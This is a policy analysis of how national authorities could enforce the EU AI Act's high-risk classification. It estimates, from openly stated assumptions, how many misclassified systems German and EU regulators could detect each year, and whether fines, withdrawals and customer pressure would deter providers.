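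### One recruitment tool in five countries

Suppose an Irish company sells a recruitment tool in Ireland, Germany, Spain, Italy and Finland. It has registered the tool as exempt, although the tool scores candidates. The German authority examines it, finds it high-risk and orders the company to comply.

| What happens next | Result in the five countries |
|---|---|
| The company corrects the tool everywhere | The problem ends in all five |
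| The company switches off the scores only in Germany | The tool stays misclassified in the other four |
| The company refuses, and nobody objects to the German restriction | Germany restricts the tool at once, and the others must follow after three months |
| The company refuses, and Ireland objects | Germany restricts the tool, but it can stay on sale elsewhere until the Commission decides |
| The company sues, and a German court suspends the order | The tool stays on sale in all five until the court rules |

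The second outcome breaks the law, because a provider must correct its system throughout the EU. But it is much easier with software than with toys, since the company only has to change a setting for German customers. The German authority must send its findings to the other national authorities, so each of them could check with a test account, though they may not.

Ireland might object because its own authority had already examined the tool and accepted the exemption. The Commission would then have to decide which reading was right, and other authorities could follow its decision in similar cases. The Act sets no time limit for the courts, and judges in different countries could disagree until the EU's Court of Justice ruled.

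All of these outcomes start with a German finding. The tool could also stay on sale because each of the five authorities expected another to examine it. If the company belonged to Google and had built the tool on Google's own model, the German authority would have to refer the provider to the AI Office.

### Working together

The Act provides for joint investigations with support from the AI Office, but only for categories of high-risk systems "found to present a serious risk" in at least two member states. That condition is hard to apply to a misclassified tool, because its provider denies that it is high-risk and there may be no evidence of harm yet. General product law is more useful because it lets authorities agree with each other, or with consumer groups and industry associations, on joint activities to find breaches in any category of product. The authorities must publish the agreement,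 which warns providers, but this matters little if the warning leads some of them to register.

Authorities also share a case database, the Information and Communication System for Market Surveillance. They must enter every product they have checked in depth, and *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), a guide by national product regulators, lists entering the product as the first step of a compliance check. An official in Lisbon could therefore see that Germany had already opened a case on a tool and choose a different tool to check. Quick checks, such as reading a product page, may never be entered in the database, so two countries could still read the same pages.

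The guide also advises authorities to approach the manufacturer or importer before, or at the same time as, the local distributor, so that one correction covers the whole EU. For AI, that means writing to the provider as well as the employer. This doesn't help with a repurposed system, where the employer's own use is the problem.

The European Artificial Intelligence Board could help authorities divide up the work, with one country taking recruitment software and another taking education. CMS notes that one of the Board's subgroups serves as the forum for market surveillance authorities. The Board can encourage a common reading of the exemption, but unlike its data protection counterpart, it can't settle a dispute, because that power belongs to the Commission.

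The Commission must designate at least one EU testing centre for AI, which will test systems at an authority's request, give technical advice and develop new methods. For small countries, the advice would be the most useful of these services, because classifying a system seldom requires a laboratory. The centre could do more for detection by building one web scanner that compares product pages in every EU language with the EU database, so that 27 countries don't each have to build their own. The Act sets no deadline for designating the centre.

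## How many misclassified systems could authorities detect in a year?

Under middle assumptions, German authorities would detect about 38 misclassified Annex III systems a year, or 4% of those on the German market. Authorities across the EU would detect about 100, or 3%. Most of the inputs are guesses, and the German estimate ranges from two detections a year under pessimistic guesses to about 200 under optimistic ones.

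### How the calculation works

The number of detections depends on how much time officials spend on classification, how long an average case takes, and how often a system they check turns out to be misclassified:

Detections = specialists × working days × share of time spent on classification × hit rate ÷ person-days per case

The detection rate is the result divided by the number of misclassified systems on the market. A "case" is any system that officials examine, including those they clear. Like the market estimate, the calculation leaves out repurposed systems.

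Staffing is the best-documented input, at least for Germany. The Federal Network Agency is due to get about 14 market surveillance specialists and the financial regulator BaFin about 20. If each works 1,600 hours a year, or 200 eight-hour days, these 34 specialists would work about 6,800 days a year. This total excludes the states' supervision of their own public bodies, because nobody has published staff numbers for it.

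Regulators may not fill all their planned posts. In reply to a question in the Bundestag, the German government reported that the equivalent of 34.18 full-time staff in the Network Agency's telecoms division worked on supervision under EU digital laws on 1 January 2026. That figure covers both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, so only some of these people worked on AI. Germany had not yet passed its AI law, and the agency may have hired since.

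The agency's 5.8 posts for complaints add nothing to the 6,800 days, because these officials don't investigate. According to the cost estimate that the government sent to the Bundestag, they work out which authority is responsible for a complaint and pass it on.

The government's explanation of the bill lists four subjects for market surveillance: the banned practices, the high-risk requirements, the transparency rules and the classification of systems. An even split would leave 25% of the specialists' time for classification, which is the middle assumption here for lack of a better basis. The share could plausibly be 10%, because banned practices will probably take priority whenever a serious case comes up, and checking whether a high-risk system is accurate and robust takes longer than classifying it. If an authority made classification a priority in its first years, its specialists might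 spend 40% of their time on it.

### How long does a case take?

Nobody has measured how long it takes to check an AI system's classification. The German cost estimate treats a year of market surveillance at the Network Agency as one case of 1,708,800 minutes, so it doesn't show how long a single check takes.

Its one figure for individual cases comes from BaFin, which expects ten cases a year in which it has to coordinate with other authorities, at 2,950 minutes each. That is 49 hours, or about six working days, per case, excluding any investigation of the provider.

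Data protection cases suggest that contested AI cases could take a lot of staff time. The Irish regulator had about 270 staff on average in 2025 and issued ten final decisions. If only a tenth of their time went into those decisions, each took about 540 person-days on average. Most AI classification cases should be far simpler than an inquiry into TikTok or Meta, but a provider with good lawyers could make one nearly as slow. Product safety is less helpful because the published results of the EU sweeps of discounts and gadgets give the number of products and failures, not staff hours.

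The estimate therefore has to be based on the work each case requires. For an undeclared system, an official has to find the product, test it, collect manuals and sales material, and establish when it first went on sale. The authority then has to explain why Annex III applies, hear the provider, issue an order and inform other countries. Forty person-days seems reasonable for a confirmed case, and about 11 for one that officials drop after testing the product. If 30% of the checked systems are misclassified, the average is about 20 person-days per system.

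A declared exemption takes less time to investigate because officials can start from the database entry and the provider's written assessment. If a confirmed case takes 20 days and a cleared one takes six, the average is about 10. The low scenario doubles both averages, and the high scenario halves them.

### What German authorities could find

The table sets out the inputs for Germany. The days go equally to declared exemptions and undeclared systems.

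| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 17 | 34 | 34 | Planned posts, half of them vacant in the low case |
| Working days per specialist | 200 | 200 | 200 | German government's planning figure |
| Share of time on classification | 10% | 25% | 40% | Guess |
| Person-days per declared exemption | 20 | 10 | 5 | Guess |
| Person-days per undeclared system | 40 | 20 | 10 | Guess |
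| Hit rate | 15% | 30% | 50% | Measured for other products |
| **Detections per year** | **about 2** | **about 38** | **about 200** | |

The hit rates come from the EU's customs checks (15%), its sweep of online discounts (30%) and the gadget tests (about half). AI authorities could fall below this range if their officials fail to recognise breaches, as New York's officials seem to have done with bias audits.

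The middle rate of 30% is cautious in one respect, because the middle estimate of the market assumes that a quarter of the high-risk systems under the new rules are misclassified, and officials who choose their targets well should exceed 30%. But they will also spend time on products that turn out not to be high-risk, or that went on sale before December 2027 and have not changed since.

The low and high results are both unlikely because each requires every guess to be wrong in the same direction. For example, an authority with half its posts empty would probably not also pick its targets badly and take twice as long over each case. A more sensible range for Germany is 15 to 80 detections a year.

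Calculating the detection rate also requires the number of misclassified systems on the German market. The middle estimate for the EU was about 3,500 at the end of 2028. Germany has just under a fifth of the EU's population, but providers sell much of their software in several countries, so more than a fifth of the misclassified systems are probably on sale there. If the share is 30%, the German market would contain about 1,050.

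More of these systems are probably undeclared than declared exempt, because a provider that registers nothing attracts less attention. The table assumes 70% are undeclared, which is another guess.

| Germany, middle scenario | Declared exemptions | Undeclared systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified systems on the market | 315 | 735 | 1,050 |
| Person-days | 850 | 850 | 1,700 |
| Cases | 85 | 42 | 127 |
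| Detections | about 25 | about 13 | about 38 |
| Detection rate | 8% | 2% | 4% |

A declared exemption is almost five times as likely to be detected as an undeclared system. If officials spent all their classification time on declared exemptions, they would make about 51 detections a year, compared with about 25 if they spent it all on undeclared systems. An authority that wanted a high annual count would therefore concentrate on providers that had registered, which would encourage other providers not to register.

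The German total is also spread unevenly across sectors. BaFin's 20 specialists can examine only financial firms, while the Network Agency's 14 must cover recruitment, education, public benefits and most of the other Annex III areas, including policing and migration. On the same assumptions, the Network Agency would make only about 16 of the 38 detections. A misclassified credit-scoring model at a German bank is therefore much more likely to be found than a misclassified CV-ranking tool.

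### A small country and the whole EU

Suppose a small country has three officials for everything under the Act. At the Network Agency, about 40% of the posts are for market surveillance. If the country divides its officials' time in the same way and spends a quarter of its market surveillance time on classification, it has 60 days a year for these cases. That is enough for four or five cases, which would lead to one or two detections. With one official and the pessimistic assumptions, the country would detect one misclassified system about every 20 years.

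Few national authorities have published staff numbers, so the EU estimate is rougher. If every country matched Germany's 34 specialists in proportion to its population, the EU would have about 180. The middle scenario assumes that the other countries have half as many specialists per person as Germany, for a total of about 110. The low scenario assumes that they have a quarter as many and that half of all posts are vacant, including Germany's.

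Half the German rate may be too pessimistic an assumption for some countries, such as Spain. Spain's AI agency has about 55 staff, according to *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kilian, 2026), a submission to the German parliament by a board member of Germany's AI industry association. Germany's Network Agency is due to get 45 posts, although Germany has many more people and, as Kilian points out, a much larger AI industry. The Spanish total covers all of the agency's work, though, and Kilian doesn't say how many of the staff are inspectors.

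Different authorities will sometimes unknowingly investigate the same product, so the EU figures below assume that a fifth of detections are duplicates. They leave out the AI Office, which has not published how many of its staff will work on classification.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials in the small country | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Its detections per year | almost none | 1 or 2 | about 14 |
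| Share of 175 misclassified systems on its market | almost 0% | 1% | 8% |
| Specialists in the EU | 35 | 110 | 180 |
| EU detections per year, without duplicates | about 3 | about 100 | about 860 |
| Share of 3,500 misclassified systems in the EU | 0.1% | 3% | 25% |

Because corrections apply throughout the EU, German and Spanish cases could lead to the correction of more misclassified systems in Estonia or Malta than those countries' own cases. The small countries' authorities would still have to handle products that are neither sold nor examined in any large country, such as school software in the local language.

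### Which guess matters most?

The next table changes one input at a time in the German calculation and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Range | Detections per year | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified systems on the German market | 70 to 6,300 | 38 | over 50% to 0.6% |
| Share of time on classification | 10% to 40% | 15 to 61 | 1.5% to 6% |
| Person-days per case | double to half | 19 to 77 | 2% to 7% |
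| Hit rate | 15% to 50% | 19 to 64 | 2% to 6% |
| Specialists in post | 17 to 34 | 19 to 38 | 2% to 4% |

The number of misclassified systems has by far the largest effect on the detection rate. The top of the detection rate's range is unrealistic. If only 70 misclassified systems were on sale in Germany, most of the products officials checked would be correctly classified, so they could not keep a hit rate of 30% and the detection rate would be well below 50%.

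The market may well contain more misclassified systems than the middle estimate. Kilian cites surveys suggesting that 20% to 40% of the AI systems companies use could be high-risk, compared with the 10% assumed here. One of the surveys comes from Kilian's association, which has an interest in showing that the Act covers many systems. If the surveys are right and the other assumptions hold, the German market contains two to four times as many misclassified systems as the middle estimate, and 38 detections would be 1% to 2% of them.

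Among the inputs an authority can control, the share of staff time spent on classification and the time spent per case matter equally. Each can change the number of misclassified systems detected fourfold. An authority might hire ten more specialists and detect no more misclassified systems because it assigned them all to deepfakes.

If a single German lawsuit took 540 person-days, as the rough Irish figure suggests, it would use almost a third of the 1,700 available and reduce the year's detections from 38 to about 26. An authority that expected this might avoid the most important providers, because they are the most likely to sue.

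### More staff, or better use of them?

The table shows what four changes would do to the middle estimate for Germany.

| Change | Detections per year | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 4% |
| Twice as many specialists | 77 | 7% |
| Better targeting, with a hit rate of 50% | 64 | 6% |
| Automated screening for undeclared systems | 54 | 5% |
| Undeclared cases handled in groups of ten | 53 | 5% |
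| All four | about 210 | 20% |

Doubling the staff has the largest and most predictable effect. It is also fairly cheap. An official in the highest grade costs the government €67.60 an hour, so the 1,700 days cost about €920,000, or €24,000 per detection. That excludes overheads and the software the authority needs, but a detection would still cost far less than the higher estimate of one small company's compliance costs.

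Germany once planned a much larger team. In an earlier draft of the law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, the economics and justice ministries estimated that the Network Agency would need 27.9 specialist posts in the first year, rising in steps to 99.7. Schäfer and colleagues put the need in the final plan at 35.2. If market surveillance posts shrank in the same proportion, the original plan would have provided about 40 market surveillance specialists instead of 14. With BaFin's 20, they would have made about 67 detections a year, or 6%.

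Even that team would have missed most of the misclassified systems. Germany would need about 470 specialists to detect half of them in a year under the middle assumptions. The true number would be higher because the remaining systems would get harder to find.

Kilian wants the government to calculate staffing from the number of high-risk systems and a realistic time per case, and to let staffing grow without a new budget negotiation each time. The method is sensible, and the estimate here uses much the same logic. But nobody knows either number yet, so in 2026 the method would also have produced a guess, though the government could have corrected it later.

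Of the ways to detect more misclassified systems, better targeting takes the fewest resources. Officials could start with contradictory database entries and tips from competitors, and drop doubtful cases early. They should still check a few systems at random each year to learn about the rest of the market, even though that lowers the hit rate.

Automated screening is useful mainly because it finds many cases at once. The scan in the earlier example found 180 products with an undeclared high-risk use, and checking all its flags would take an official about 42 days. German authorities could handle only about 42 undeclared cases a year in the middle scenario, so one scan would give them more than four years of work. Under the table's assumptions, screening cuts the average undeclared case from 20 days to 15 and raises the hit rate for these cases to 50%. The gain is modest because officials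 must still investigate each product and write a decision that would hold up in court.

A lighter procedure would make better use of the scan. Officials could open a test account for each of the 180 products, record the ranking feature and write to the provider with a short explanation of why the system is high-risk. At three days per product, this would take 540 days, which the authorities could manage. They would detect about a quarter of the undeclared systems in Germany. Some providers would correct their classification at once, but each refusal would require a full case, and the authorities could not handle many of those in the same year.

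This resembles the Irish data protection regulator's amicable resolutions, which seldom settle whether a practice is legal. AI authorities could partly avoid this problem by publishing short, anonymous summaries of the products they considered high-risk, so that other providers could compare their own products with them.

Grouping similar cases also saves time on legal work. Ten sellers of CV-ranking software may all argue that recruiters make the decisions. If officials answer that argument in a first case that takes 20 days, the other nine might take eight days each, for an average of about nine days across all ten. Schäfer and colleagues report that Germany's parliament has made grouping easier within the country by setting up a committee of federal and state authorities at the Network Agency. Across the EU, avoiding duplicates alone would raise the middle estimate from about 100 detections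 to 125.

The last row of the table assumes that screening shortens grouped cases by a quarter, as it does single cases. This gives about 210 detections, or one misclassified system in five. Few authorities are likely to manage all four changes in their first years, and each change depends on experienced staff.

### Would the threat of a fine be enough?

A low detection rate would matter less if the risk of a large fine deterred providers from misclassifying their systems. Tax offices audit few people each year, and most people still file a return. On this view, an authority needs only enough cases to make the threat believable.

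Whether that works for a company that decides purely by calculating the risk depends on the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. At the middle detection rate, an undeclared system has about an 8% chance of being detected over five years. The table assumes that a quarter of detections lead to a fine and that the fine is a third of the maximum. The first assumption is close to the share of sanctions among the French data protection authority's corrective measures in 2024 (87 of 331).

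| Provider of an undeclared system | Turnover of €5 million | Turnover of €1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €150,000 | €30 million |
| Assumed fine | €50,000 | €10 million |
| Chance of detection within five years | 8% | 8% |
| Chance that a detection leads to a fine | 25% | 25% |
| **Expected fine over five years** | **about €1,000** | **about €200,000** |

For the small company, the expected fine is below even the Commission's low estimate of compliance costs, €6,000 to €7,000. The expected fine would equal that cost only if the company had about an even chance of being detected within five years. On the higher estimate, complying costs more than the maximum fine, so no detection rate would be enough.

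Fines matter more to the large company. Its expected fine is about equal to the higher estimate of what a 50-person company would spend in the first year to make one product compliant. A large company often already has a quality-management system, so complying may cost it less. Authorities are also more likely to check a well-known product, so its true chance of detection is higher than 8%.

The Network Agency will not be able to impose many fines. Under the cost estimate, it has about 2,660 hours a year for fines covering every kind of breach of the Act. At 100 hours per fine, which is optimistic when a company contests it, that would allow about 27. Providers would hear about the first few and might overestimate the risk for a while.

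The expected fine also doesn't deter a provider that doesn't know it has broken the law. The estimate of how many systems are misclassified is based on unclear cases, in which many providers will have misread Annex III or the exemption. Clear guidelines and published examples would do more than larger fines to help them classify their systems correctly.

### Customers, reputation and lawsuits

A forced withdrawal can worry a small company more than a fine. If the provider with a turnover of €5 million had to take its only product off the market for three months, it would lose about €1.25 million in sales. If half of detections led to such a withdrawal, the expected loss over five years would be about €50,000, or about 50 times the expected fine. That is more than the Commission's estimate of compliance costs, but less than the higher estimate.

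An appeal may not delay the loss, because the German bill allowed some decisions, including all of BaFin's, to take effect while the company was challenging them. Kilian warned that this could bankrupt a company whose only product was the affected system, and asked parliament to limit the rule to cases of serious danger. A provider of credit-scoring software therefore has more reason to classify it carefully than a provider of recruitment software, which may be able to keep selling its product during an appeal.

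A provider that claims a doubtful exemption has less to lose, because it can correct the system in time and keep selling it. But its chance of being caught is about one in three over five years, which may lead some providers to leave the database.

Customers can enforce the rules without an authority. A large bank or employer that buys recruitment or credit software may ask for the declaration of conformity, and its lawyers may not accept a vague answer. Article 26(8) of the Act forbids public bodies to use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database, but a buyer that accepts the provider's claim that the system is low-risk will not check the database. Customer pressure should work best among closely supervised buyers, such as banks, and worst among small employers.

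Reputation works in a similar way. A recruitment company that sells to well-known employers could lose several of them after one newspaper story about hidden rankings. A company whose software sorts tenants or pupils for a few local offices has much less to lose, and reporters are less likely to look at it.

Rejected job applicants who suspect discrimination can sue the employer whether or not the software was registered. In Germany, companies can also ask a court to stop a competitor that gains an advantage by breaking rules on market conduct. No court has yet decided whether the AI Act's high-risk duties are rules of that kind. If they are, a compliant provider could sue a rival over a misclassified system without waiting for the Network Agency to act.
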